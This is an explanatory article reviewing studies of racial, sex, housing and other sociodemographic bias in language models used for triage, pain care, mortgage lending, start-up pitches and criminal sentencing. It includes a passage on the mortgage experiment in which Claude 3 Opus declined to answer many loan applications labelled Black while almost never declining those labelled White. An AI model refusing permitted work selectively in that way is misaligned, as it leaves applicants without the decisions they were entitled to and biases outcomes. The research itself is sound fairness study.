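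Some individual models showed larger shifts in testing and treatment. Labeling a patient as high-income raised the level of testing recommended by Qwen-2-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by an average of 0.22 steps on a four-step scale from no tests to advanced imaging. Labeling a patient as unhoused raised the level of care recommended by Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini model by an average of 0.23 steps on a similar scale from outpatient care to intensive care.

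The mental health results are much harder to attribute to chance. Across the nine models, the labels in the table raised recommendations for a mental health assessment by 2.5 to 32 percentage points. Omar and colleagues give examples in which at least five models recommended an assessment only after the team added a label, including a 45-year-old with back pain from lifting a heavy box. Two physicians who reviewed these cases saw no reason for an assessment. In four of the five published examples, the label "heterosexual" had the same effect, which suggests that the models were responding partly to the mention of sexual orientation itself. Doctors seldom record sexual orientation for a patient with a strained back, so a model may treat its presence as a sign that the visit concerns the patient's personal life.

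### The opposite result in dizzy patients

In 2026 some of the same researchers ran a similar test on dizziness alone. Dizziness can result from a harmless inner-ear problem, anxiety or a stroke, so the right course is often unclear. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues wrote 100 synthetic emergency cases and gave each to 12 models in a neutral form and with each of 33 labels. The models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version, ten times each, which produced 2.04 million responses.

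The labels again shifted mental health referrals the most, but this time they reduced them. Referrals fell by 7.7 percentage points for homeless patients (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 9.5), by 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and by 12.2 points for Black transgender women. The income result also changed direction, with a low-income label raising recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 points (2.1 to 5.8).

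The reason for the reversal is unclear. The models were not all the same. Anxiety is also a recognised cause of dizziness, so the models may have referred many dizzy patients even without a label, which would leave the rate more room to fall than in a case of back pain. The intervals are narrow for a study of 100 cases, probably because they reflect the number of responses rather than cases.

The gaps were largest in ambiguous cases and shrank when the description contained clearer diagnostic information. A model may rely more on social labels when it has little other information, or ambiguous cases may lie closer to the decision threshold. In either case, social labels would be most likely to change a recommendation at the start of a visit, when a triage nurse or chatbot has only a short account of the symptoms.

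### Race and sex together in triage

Lee, Shang and colleagues examined combinations of race and sex in real triage records in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026, first posted in 2025). They took the records of 205 patients from a public database of US emergency visits, removed those with mostly missing data, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. Seven models, run at temperature zero, rated the resulting 2,280 records on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent). The table gives the average ratings for four of the 12 groups.

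| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Significant effect of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.47 | 2.48 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.87 | 2.90 | 2.86 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.75 | 2.58 | 2.58 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.02 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.52 | Yes |
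| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 | No |

Five models changed their urgency ratings according to race, and most of these changes went in the opposite direction to known disparities in hospitals. Claude 3 Sonnet rated Black women more than half a level more urgent than white men with identical records. GPT-4o mini and both Claude models also gave women higher priority than men overall. The widest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which rated Native Hawaiian women 2.38 on average, two-thirds of a level more urgent than white men.

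White men ranked last, or tied for last, in only three of the seven models Lee and colleagues tested, although their paper describes white men as the least preferred group in every model. GPT-4o gave its lowest priority to American Indian patients. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of race, sex or the combination of the two. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused the preferences by overcorrecting for discrimination, but they did not test this.

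Asking four of the models to reason step by step narrowed most of the gaps. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. In GPT-4o, however, a combined effect of race and sex was significant only with step-by-step reasoning.

### Extra care as harm or benefit

When bias leads a model to rate a patient as more urgent, that patient may be seen sooner, but others may have to wait longer. If a hospital used GPT-4o mini to order its waiting-room queue, a white man could wait behind less seriously ill patients because of the race and sex in his record.

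Unneeded care can also harm patients. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to further procedures. Hospital admission carries a risk of infection and lost earnings, and in the United States it often leads to a large bill. Omar and colleagues add that excessive care wastes resources and can deepen mistrust between patients and doctors.

A needless mental health referral can also lead doctors to attribute a physical illness to the patient's state of mind. In one example from Omar's team, a 70-year-old with high blood pressure has severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of a tear in the body's main artery. At least five models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. The models answered a separate question about urgency, so this result does not show that they would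 have delayed a scan. But a mental health note in the file could change how the next doctor interprets the pain.

If nurses give Black patients too low a priority, a model that rates the same patients as slightly more urgent could bring the final decision closer to what they need, but only if its shift applies to the patients whom the nurses underrate and is about the right size. The studies give little reason to expect either. The shifts differ from model to model, and the shift of two-thirds of a level in GPT-4o mini applies to Native Hawaiian women, not to the groups that hospitals are known to disadvantage most. A hospital that wanted to correct its nurses' bias could measure it and adjust for it directly.

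Whether extra care benefits a patient depends on the patient's actual need. The Mount Sinai study uses physicians' judgments as a baseline for that need, but physicians can share the same biases. Later outcomes, such as whether a patient turned out to need intensive care, would be better evidence of need.

### Whether differences in risk could justify the gaps

Housing is the most plausibly relevant of these attributes to medical care. A homeless patient may have nowhere to rest, store medicine or receive a follow-up call, so a doctor could reasonably admit someone they would otherwise send home. This would explain why some models recommended admission more often for homeless patients. But homelessness does not make a given set of symptoms more urgent on arrival.

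Depression is more common among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people, and Omar and colleagues accept that this may account for part of the increase in mental health referrals. GPT-4o's outputs often included this explanation. But a higher rate of depression can't explain why the label "heterosexual" also prompted referrals, or why homelessness raised them in the Mount Sinai study and lowered them in dizzy patients. The appropriate adjustment might be a different size for back pain than for dizziness, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for it to change direction.

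Income is the least defensible reason to vary a medical recommendation. Patients with little money have more trouble returning for a second visit, which is a reason to test them thoroughly the first time. The nine models in the Mount Sinai study tended to recommend less testing for poorer patients, as US hospitals do.

For race, a true difference in risk could conceivably explain the pooled shift of under two points in urgent triage, but not a shift of half a level or more on a five-level scale. Sex is more complicated because it is sometimes medically relevant. Lee's team counted every difference between men and women as bias because the Severity Index has no separate rules for them, but they acknowledge that sex may justify some differences in practice.

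### Tests of newer models

The most thorough test of models' pain treatment recommendations found almost no effect of race or sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 50 cases written by a clinician and six of their own to 17 models, some in several configurations. They described each patient as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian and as a man or a woman, either with an explicit label or through a name, and compared each group with white men. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

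The results also limit how large any undetected effect could be. In the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a difference larger than a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale. The opioid results were less precise, but 229 of 238 comparisons ruled out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often a model offered the drugs. For comparison, an earlier study of a real emergency department found that 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid.

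Six differences remained significant after a weaker correction applied within each model. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. The increases in pain ratings were less than 0.2 points, too small to matter to a patient. Responses differed far more between models than between patient groups. For the same white male patients, Google's Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B in 93%.

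Earlier work on pain suggests that this kind of bias has declined. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender in the same clinician's cases, but a 2025 study by Cameron Young and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases. Young and Matthews, who describe both studies, think that training models to follow instructions and human preferences may have removed the most direct form of the bias. The models in their own study were mostly small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, and did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health also found no significant effect of race or sex.

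Triage results are less reassuring. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), also by Young and Matthews, swapped the patient's gender in more than 9,000 cases based on real emergency visits and tested five models, including Gemini 3 Flash. The swap changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions. Some of these changes are probably noise, since models also change some decisions when the case stays the same, but *EQUITRIAGE* reports shifts in a consistent direction as well.

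Homelessness may be a more persistent problem than race. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 triage study by Jarrett and colleagues, who judged changes in priority against what later happened to the patients. Homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use caused harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not. This may be because developers have trained models to be careful about race and sex but have paid less attention to other stigmatised traits.

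### Written cases and real records

Nearly all of these studies insert an explicit label into a short, tidy case. This can be realistic for race and sex, because hospital records often have fields for them, and software that passes the whole record to a model will include them, much as Lee's team did. It is less realistic for income or sexual orientation, which seldom appear as an adjective in front of the symptoms.

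Some designs draw even more attention to the label. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), the altered cases contain an extra block headed "Additional Patient Context", while the prompt includes an instruction to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar details. The heading suggests that the information is relevant, which conflicts with the instruction. Results from such a test may not apply to a note that mentions a shelter address in passing.

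Explicit labels could lead a study to overstate bias, because they make the trait conspicuous, or to understate it, because they make a model more cautious. The pain study by Young and Matthews used both explicit labels and names, so the two can be compared directly. Labels produced a slight tendency to rate Black patients' pain higher than white patients', and names produced a weaker one. Names did not reveal a hidden bias against Black or Hispanic patients. No comparable test exists for housing or income.

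The choice of names can also produce misleading results. In the six cases written for the pain study, Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. Patients named Todd Walsh received about the same ratings as the other groups. A study that had used only Greg Baker to represent white men might have reported a bias against them.

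Real records also contain the results of earlier human judgments, and these experiments cannot detect bias in those judgments because they change only the label on a finished record. In a pilot for the pain study, each case stated the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. Young and Matthews removed the ratings because a model that copies a number cannot show any bias of its own. In a hospital, the number may come from a nurse who has already doubted the patient, and a model that copies it will pass on the nurse's bias even if it ignores race and sex. Bias can also affect which tests clinicians order and which symptoms they write down.

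## Race, sex and other personal traits in lending and sentencing

In triage tests, several models gave Black patients higher priority than white patients with identical records. In the most detailed test of mortgage decisions, however, models treated Black applicants worse. Results for sex are also mixed. In criminal sentencing, the same trait can lead one model to give a shorter sentence and another to give a longer one.

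### Race and credit scores in 1,000 mortgage applications

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports the mortgage test, the Lehigh University experiment that National Mortgage News described. The team reduced each of the 1,000 real applications to a short list of facts, such as the loan amount, the property's value and the applicant's income and debts. The federal records leave out credit scores, so the team tested every application with scores of 640, 715 and 790, which range from "fair" to "very good". At each score, they labelled the applicant once as Black and once as white, making six versions of every application. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, decided whether to approve each loan and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

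It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with the same file, and it offered them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average. The team estimated the approval gap with a regression:

approval = b₁ × credit score + b₂ × Black + loan constant + error

"Black" is 1 if the application is labeled Black and 0 otherwise. The loan constant accounts for everything that the six versions of an application share, so b₂ measures only the effect of the label. Because every application appears equally often under both labels, b₂ equals the net shift.

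Bowen and colleagues converted the gap into credit scores. A 61-point difference in credit score changed approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the label "Black" had about the same effect as a credit score 120 points lower. For interest rates, the equivalent was about 30 points. The 120-point figure depends heavily on which applicants are used to measure the effect of credit scores. In slides for a January 2026 talk by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), a 61-point fall in the score lowered approvals by 1.9 percentage points among white applicants and by 6.7 among Black applicants. Based on the effect among white applicants, the label was equivalent to a fall of more than 270 points, which is well beyond the range of scores in the test. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 95% of white applicants and their scores had little effect on its decisions, so credit scores are a poor unit for measuring the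 gap in its approvals.

The gaps were larger for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 percentage points. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an identical white borrower. A fixed penalty for Black applicants would explain some of the increase in the approval gap, because weak applicants are closer to the approval threshold. But interest rates have no such threshold, and that gap also widened. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have given more weight to race when the rest of the application was weak.

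Other traits had smaller effects. Hispanic applicants faced roughly half the disadvantage of Black applicants, and Asian and white applicants did slightly better than applicants with no stated race. The model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them 0.17 points more. It showed no significant difference between men and women.

### Names, cities and an instruction to avoid bias

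A lender is unlikely to write an applicant's race into a prompt, so the team also tried less direct signals. One version used names that more than 80% of respondents to an earlier survey had perceived as Black, or as white. Another gave the applicant's city, using the places in each state with the highest and lowest share of Black residents. The team also repeated the original test with a sentence added before each question, once telling the model to "use no bias" in the decision and once telling it to comply with fair lending law.

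| Signal of race and instruction | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Explicit label, "use no bias" | none detected | 0.14 |
| Explicit label, comply with fair lending law | about 2.5 | about 0.25 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.06 |

When names signaled race, the approval gap was 15% as large as with an explicit label, and the interest rate gap was 29% as large. City is a weak signal of race in many places. In twelve states, the two cities' shares of Black residents differed by less than five percentage points, so the gap could be larger than the small average where the cities differ more. As in any test that uses names, the model may have been responding partly to social class.

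The instruction to avoid bias took little effort and worked surprisingly well, at least in this one model. It closed the gap without treating white applicants more harshly. Their approval rate stayed about the same and their interest rates fell by 0.11 points, while rates for Black applicants fell by 0.32. The legal version of the instruction was more specific but less effective. Bowen and colleagues had guessed that it might be less effective because its wording is further removed from the decision.

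The training data of leading models includes the text of US lending regulations, but this was not enough to prevent bias without such an instruction. When the team asked GPT-4 Turbo in March 2024 whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals".

### Differences among the eight models

Bowen's team ran the labelled applications through seven more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models offered Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants, but approval results varied more. Meta's small Llama 3 model approved every application yet still gave Black applicants higher rates, so a lender that checked only approvals would have found no bias.

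Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the more capable of the two Claude models, approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than white applicants, a much larger gap than in the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Opus also gave a usable answer to 74% of applications from Black applicants after up to ten attempts, compared with nearly 100% for white applicants. When it declined, it often objected to the inclusion of race, but it almost never declined applications labeled "White", which also stated the applicant's race. In a working system, an unanswered application might go to the back of a queue for manual review, a delay that the approval gap doesn't measure. The missing answers also make the gap harder to interpret, since Opus may have declined different kinds of applications from those it answered.

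### How human lenders compare

Human lenders' decisions also differ by race, but most of the difference reflects applicants' finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used confidential data on US mortgage applications. It found that lenders denied minority applicants 1 to 2 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar credit scores, debt and other recorded risk factors. It also showed that risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of this gap.

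GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 8.5 points is at least four times the unexplained gap among human lenders. When names replaced race labels, the model's gap was 1.3 points, which is within the human range. These comparisons are inexact because the human figure is what remains after a statistical adjustment, and it could be too high or too low if the adjustment missed something. The model's figures come from an experiment that changed only the race label or name. A lender that gave a model the applicant's name and no race label would probably see a disparity closer to 1.3 points.

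Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found that minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer, while differences in cost were close to zero. The eight language models showed almost the reverse pattern, with a gap in interest rates in all of them and a gap in approvals in only some. Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing Fair Lending*, examined legal actions from 1991 to 2023 and found that after settling discrimination cases, lenders denied significantly fewer Black applicants, enough to offset their earlier gap relative to competitors.

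### Whether the higher rates matched a higher risk

To see whether the model's rates reflected real risk, Bowen's team matched 1,000 approved loans to records from the mortgage company Freddie Mac, which contain the borrowers' true credit scores and later payments. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's rates were still 0.30 percentage points higher on average for Black borrowers. After the team accounted for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, the gap fell to 0.055 points, which is not statistically significant. When the prompt included the borrower's actual race, the gap after the same adjustment was 0.43 points.

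Bowen and colleagues conclude that the extra charge is unlikely to maximise profit, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. The evidence that the rates were similar is thin. Black borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind, with a standard error of 4.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +9 points. That range is wide given that only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind, and the study could easily have missed a difference in either direction large enough to matter to a lender. Even a real difference would not make the charge acceptable under US lending law, but knowing whether there was one would help show whether the model's charge reflected prejudice or a crude statistical guess.

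The result without race in the prompt is more useful to a lender. It suggests that a model given only financial details and the borrower's state can set rates without a detectable racial gap beyond what credit risk explains. A fuller application, with a name, an address and a letter of explanation, would contain more clues to the borrower's race than this test did.

All eight models date from April 2024 or earlier. In a 2026 audit, Arcuschin and colleagues found shifts in loan decisions that favoured women and minority applicants, so the 2024 gaps are not a reliable guide to how current models behave.

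### Start-up founders who avoid last place but win no more often

In the Yale study *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* (2026), Botelho and Wang asked a GPT model to evaluate identical start-up pitches, changing only the founder's name to suggest a different race or sex. Across 26,000 evaluations, the model did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented groups. It ranked them last less often, but it did not choose them as winners any more often. Pitches attributed to white women, Black men and Black women received slightly higher scores than those attributed to white men, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *AI評估表面公正實則不公平 研究揭露大型語言模型潛藏偏見*).

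The effect of this shift depends on where an investor sets the cutoff. An investor who uses the model to discard the weakest pitches would keep more founders from underrepresented groups, but one who funds only the best pitch would fund the same mix of founders as without the shift. An audit of average scores would show the same small advantage in both cases.

Botelho and Wang call the pattern symbolic compliance, meaning that the model suppresses open discrimination without changing how it evaluates people. The rankings alone are weak support for this reading, because fair treatment would also give identical pitches equal chances of winning. Their other experiment is better evidence. The model gave a second opinion on pitches that a simulated human evaluator had marked down. It raised the scores more readily when the evaluator's reasons referred openly to the founder's identity than when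 the same bias was phrased as a neutral business criticism, and even then the corrections were limited. A model in that role would let through bias phrased as neutral criticism, which is the form a careful evaluator is most likely to use.

### Prison sentences in Chinese criminal cases

The widest test of personal traits in sentencing uses Chinese law. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, varied 65 characteristics in 1,100 Chinese court documents. Some describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and religion. Others describe the proceedings, including the level of the court, whether the trial was broadcast online and the traits of the judge. For each characteristic, the researchers replaced the sentence in the document that stated it with alternatives, which gave 177,100 versions of the case facts. They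 removed cases in which the characteristic could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then instructed 16 models to act as a judge and sentence the defendant.

The team used three measures:

- **Inconsistency** is the share of documents in which the sentence changes when a label changes. It corresponds to the flip rate, except that a sentence has many possible values, so a change of one month counts as much as a change of ten years.
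- **Bias** is a consistent effect of a label on the length of the sentence. The team estimated it with a regression on the logarithm of the sentence, comparing versions of the same document, so that each effect is roughly a percentage change.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that a model's sentences are further from the real judge's sentences for one group than for another. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both a man and a woman, and the model gives him 100 and her 200. The model is biased, but it is equally inaccurate for both, so it passes this third test.

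At temperature zero, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 58.8% across 15 models, with a median of 17.3%. Hu and colleagues describe this as evidence of unfairness, but some of it is probably noise, which they did not subtract. When they raised the temperature to 1, inconsistency rose above 50% in most of the models they tested.

The team made 96 comparisons per model to test for bias. Chance alone would produce about ten statistically significant results at the 10% level. The models had between 12 and 39, and for 14 of the 15 models the total was too high to attribute to chance. A defendant's wealth was among the labels that most often had an effect.

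Most individual effects were modest, and they often differed in direction. The table gives the change in sentence length for three models from Chinese developers.

| Model | Woman instead of man | Ethnic minority instead of Han | Penniless instead of a million in savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | −3% | +2% | −5% |
| GLM-4 Flash | +6% | −9% | −11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +11% | −10% | not significant |

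On a five-year sentence, 11% is more than six months. Hu and colleagues write that models that respond to the defendant's sex generally treat women more leniently, as studies have found human judges do. GLM-4 did so, but GLM-4 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B treated men more leniently. Both GLM models gave poorer defendants shorter sentences, which one would not expect if the models had simply absorbed a prejudice against the poor.

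The judge's traits had effects of a similar size. All three models gave sentences 6% to 7% longer when the file described the judge as penniless rather than rich. The judge's wealth has no bearing on the crime, and it is hard to think of a social prejudice that would explain the difference. This suggests that some effects of a defendant's traits may also be accidents of how a model processes added words, rather than the result of stereotypes about the group.

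Hu's team also reports that more accurate models tend to be more biased, and suggests that models learning from real judgments pick up unfair patterns along with correct ones. Differences in random variation could also explain the result. The measure of bias counts significant effects, and a model with less random variation will produce more of them even if each effect is no larger. Less variation would also tend to improve accuracy. The same problem affects the finding that fewer labels were significant at the higher temperature. Comparing the average size of the effects would help to separate the two explanations.

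These models are also too inaccurate to set sentences. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence cannot be more than 100% too short, so many must have been far too long. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger ones in their sample were fairer.

### Sexual orientation and simulated juries

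*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* (2026) reports a test of sexual orientation bias across six models and several kinds of offence. In 3,236 sentencing recommendations, heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The difference was concentrated in cases where sexual orientation was relevant to the story, and adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced but did not remove it. In Hu's results, by contrast, GLM-4 Flash gave bisexual defendants sentences about 2% longer than those it gave heterosexual defendants. The two studies differ in models, law and kind of case, so both findings may be real in their own settings.

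The concentration in certain cases raises a design problem. If a defendant's sexual orientation is part of the story, it may suggest a motive, a history of harassment or a relationship between the people involved, and some of these could legitimately affect a sentence. A line in the file that only states the defendant's orientation doesn't suggest any of these, but it makes the case less realistic.

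Jury simulations add a complication because the model plays people who may have biases of their own. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generates jurors with different ideologies and decides each case for two groups of defendants, with and without a statement from the defendant. The model gives brief reasons for each verdict and decides again if a later check finds that the verdict conflicts with them. This makes the simulated verdicts more coherent, but it also removes verdicts that a trait might have shifted without any support in the reasons, which are the most useful ones for a bias audit.

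### Choosing between a man and a woman

The strongest evidence of an advantage for women comes from tests in which a model has to choose between two people. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models 24 kinds of decision. Half were about who should receive a benefit, such as a mortgage, a promotion or an organ transplant, and half were about who should face a harm, such as eviction, deportation or a harsher sentence. Rozado presented each pair of documents twice, with the sexes swapped, so that neither sex had the better documents overall.

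In the favourable decisions, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if sex made no difference. Because the sexes were swapped between the two documents, a choice based only on their quality would favour the same document both times, and each sex would win once. A woman can win both times only if something other than the documents affects the choice. The share of pairs in which the woman won twice was 12.8 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. The preference was significant in ten of the 12 favourable decisions, including mortgages, but not in the two medical ones.

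In the unfavourable decisions, the models chose the woman 48.7% of the time. They showed no significant difference between the sexes when recommending a harsher sentence for one of two accomplices. The only unfavourable decision with a significant difference was a dispute between partners, in which the models more often blamed the man.

The models chose white candidates very slightly less often in the favourable decisions, but this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the field that stated ethnicity and left only the names. The order of the two candidates had a larger effect than either trait, and the first one listed won 57.2% of the favourable decisions.

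Studies of blame have found a similar bias in favour of women. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) gave four models accounts of everyday disputes in which the narrator asks whether they were in the wrong. The models were less likely to blame the narrator when the narrator was changed to a woman. Changing the other person to a woman had a more consistent effect, and 69% to 84% of the verdicts that changed favoured her. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) found that models responded more punitively to men than to women for the same misconduct. In conflicts between partners, models placed all the blame on the man 23% more often, and the gap was smaller in other settings.

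### Why the direction varies

The direction of bias may have changed in newer models. The 2024 models in Bowen's experiment disadvantaged Black applicants, while the newer ones in Rozado's, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were close to parity on ethnicity. Kearns, in *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, describes a hiring study in which models rated women and people of colour above white men with the same résumés and interview transcripts. But these studies also differ in task and method. Bowen's models judged one applicant at a time, while Rozado's chose between two, where a slight preference can decide a close choice. Rozado cites an earlier study in which a preference for women appeared when models compared two candidates and nearly disappeared when they assessed each one alone. Hu's team, which used one task throughout, found no relation between a model's release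 date and its bias.

The direction of bias can change with the task, even within a single model. Claude 3 Sonnet approved fewer Black applicants in the mortgage experiment and charged them more. In the triage test by Lee and colleagues, the same model rated Black patients as more urgent than white patients with identical records. These results may have a common cause, which calling one discrimination and the other favouritism could obscure. A model that associates Black people with bad outcomes in general would overestimate both a Black borrower's risk of default and a Black patient's risk of serious illness, which would harm the borrower but might help the patient. Researchers have not tested this directly, but they could do so by asking a model to estimate both risks.

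The human writing in the training data may be enough to explain the results for sex. Psychologists have found that people tend to think more favourably of women than of men, which is known as the "women are wonderful" effect. Studies have also found that human judges are lenient towards women. A model that learned these attitudes from text would blame men more often even if its developer had not tried to correct for sexism. This explanation fits loans and promotions less well, because the usual concern there is that people favour men.

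Many researchers suspect that these biases come from the second stage of training, which is based on human preferences, and there is suggestive evidence for this. Claude 3 Opus refused far more often when the applicant was Black, which looks like a learned caution about race. In the start-up study, a model corrected open prejudice more readily than disguised prejudice, which fits with training that focused on recognisable cases. Rozado names several possible sources, including the choice of training text, the views of the people who rate answers, and the training of new models on older models' outputs, but he did not test any of them. A proper test of the second stage would be to give a model the same cases before and after it and see whether the direction of the bias changed.

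Whether a trait is stated or implied explains the size of the effects better than their direction. Removing the label and leaving only names reduced the disadvantage of Black applicants in Bowen's experiment and the advantage of women in Rozado's (from 56.4% to 54.1%), but reversed neither. An explicit label seems to strengthen whatever tendency a model already has, which is a reason to be cautious about large effects from tests that use labels, whichever group they favour.

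The evidence so far suggests that the task best explains the direction of a model's bias, because the comparison involving Claude 3 Sonnet keeps the model the same. Training probably matters too, but nobody has isolated its effect in lending or sentencing. A model's result in one field is therefore a poor guide to even the direction of its bias in another.

### Equal treatment and equal results

If a model favours a group that has often faced unfair treatment, some people will see this as a fault and others as a partial remedy. Rozado describes the two positions as individual fairness and group fairness. Individual fairness means treating two people with the same relevant record alike, whatever group they belong to. Group fairness sometimes requires treating people differently to make results more equal between groups that start from unequal positions.

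The disagreement is partly mathematical. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B will default. In both groups, a model flags 80% of those who will default and mistakenly flags 10% of those who will repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 67% |

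A flag is therefore wrong more than half the time in group A but only a third of the time in group B. The lender can make flags equally reliable for both groups only by giving up equal error rates. When default rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the reliability of flags, the rate of false alarms and the share of defaulters missed cannot all be equal across groups. Rozado presents the conflict as between the first two, but those can be equal if the model misses a different share of defaulters in each group.

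This conflict arises because real groups differ. It does not justify the shifts in the experiments above, because the two versions of a mortgage application differ only in a label or a name. The experiments measure only individual fairness, so Rozado recommends hiding traits from the model where possible and also monitoring results by group.

Supporters of group fairness reasonably argue that treating everyone alike preserves the effects of earlier discrimination. A lender with a history of refusing qualified Black applicants, for instance, might owe Black applicants more than neutrality. Opponents reply that going beyond neutrality harms people who did nothing wrong, such as a low-income white applicant who loses a loan to someone with an identical file. They also object that race and sex are crude measures of who has suffered a disadvantage.

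The shifts researchers have found are hard to defend on either view. They violate individual fairness by definition. They are also poorly suited to correcting past discrimination, since a preference for women in mortgage decisions does not address the gap that minority applicants face, and the direction of the shift in sentencing can depend on which model a court uses. Someone who wants to correct for past discrimination would need to decide whom to help and by how much, openly enough for others to object.

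## Dialect, tone and writing style

Even if a lender deletes an applicant's name and race from a file before a model reads it, the spelling, grammar and tone of anything the applicant wrote remain. Writing style correlates with race, age, schooling and first language, so it can act as a proxy for them. A model may also respond to the style itself. If it treats misspellings as a sign of carelessness, it will penalise anyone who types in a hurry, though people writing in a second language will probably be penalised more often. Arcuschin and colleagues found that lending decisions shifted with both formal tone and English proficiency.

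In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) removed the words that revealed patients' sex from medical messages, then asked each model to guess it. Even without those words, recommendations differed between patients the models took for men and those they took for women. The guess may not have caused the difference, since messages that read as a woman's may also describe different complaints.

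### Colourful and uncertain patients

The most detailed test of tone, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares models with doctors on 6,232 scenarios built from 1,954 medical cases. GPT-4o wrote up to four new versions of each case. One swapped the patient's sex and another removed any sign of it, after the team had excluded cases involving pregnancy, the prostate and other sex-specific matters. The other two made the patient sound more colourful or more uncertain. GPT-4o changed the tone only of Reddit posts and messages from invented cancer patients, because the other cases do not contain a patient's own words.

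The changes in tone were slight. One Reddit user asked about arms that "sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The colourful version added "really", and the uncertain version replaced "Should I be worried?!" with "I'm not sure if I should be worried?"

Five models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios, which produced 7,356 annotations. Three physicians read each scenario, and none read two versions of the same case. The team treated the physicians' majority answer to the original version as correct for every version.

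On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The table shows how much the accuracy of each changed after the rewrites, in percentage points. The first three columns cover only the Reddit posts and cancer messages, and were calculated from the study's separate results for each set of cases. The last column covers all four sets and averages all the rewrites, but includes only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

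| | Sex swapped or removed | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone | Physicians' majority unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −4 | −5 | −3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | −10 | −9 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −6 | −5 | −6 | −3.5 |
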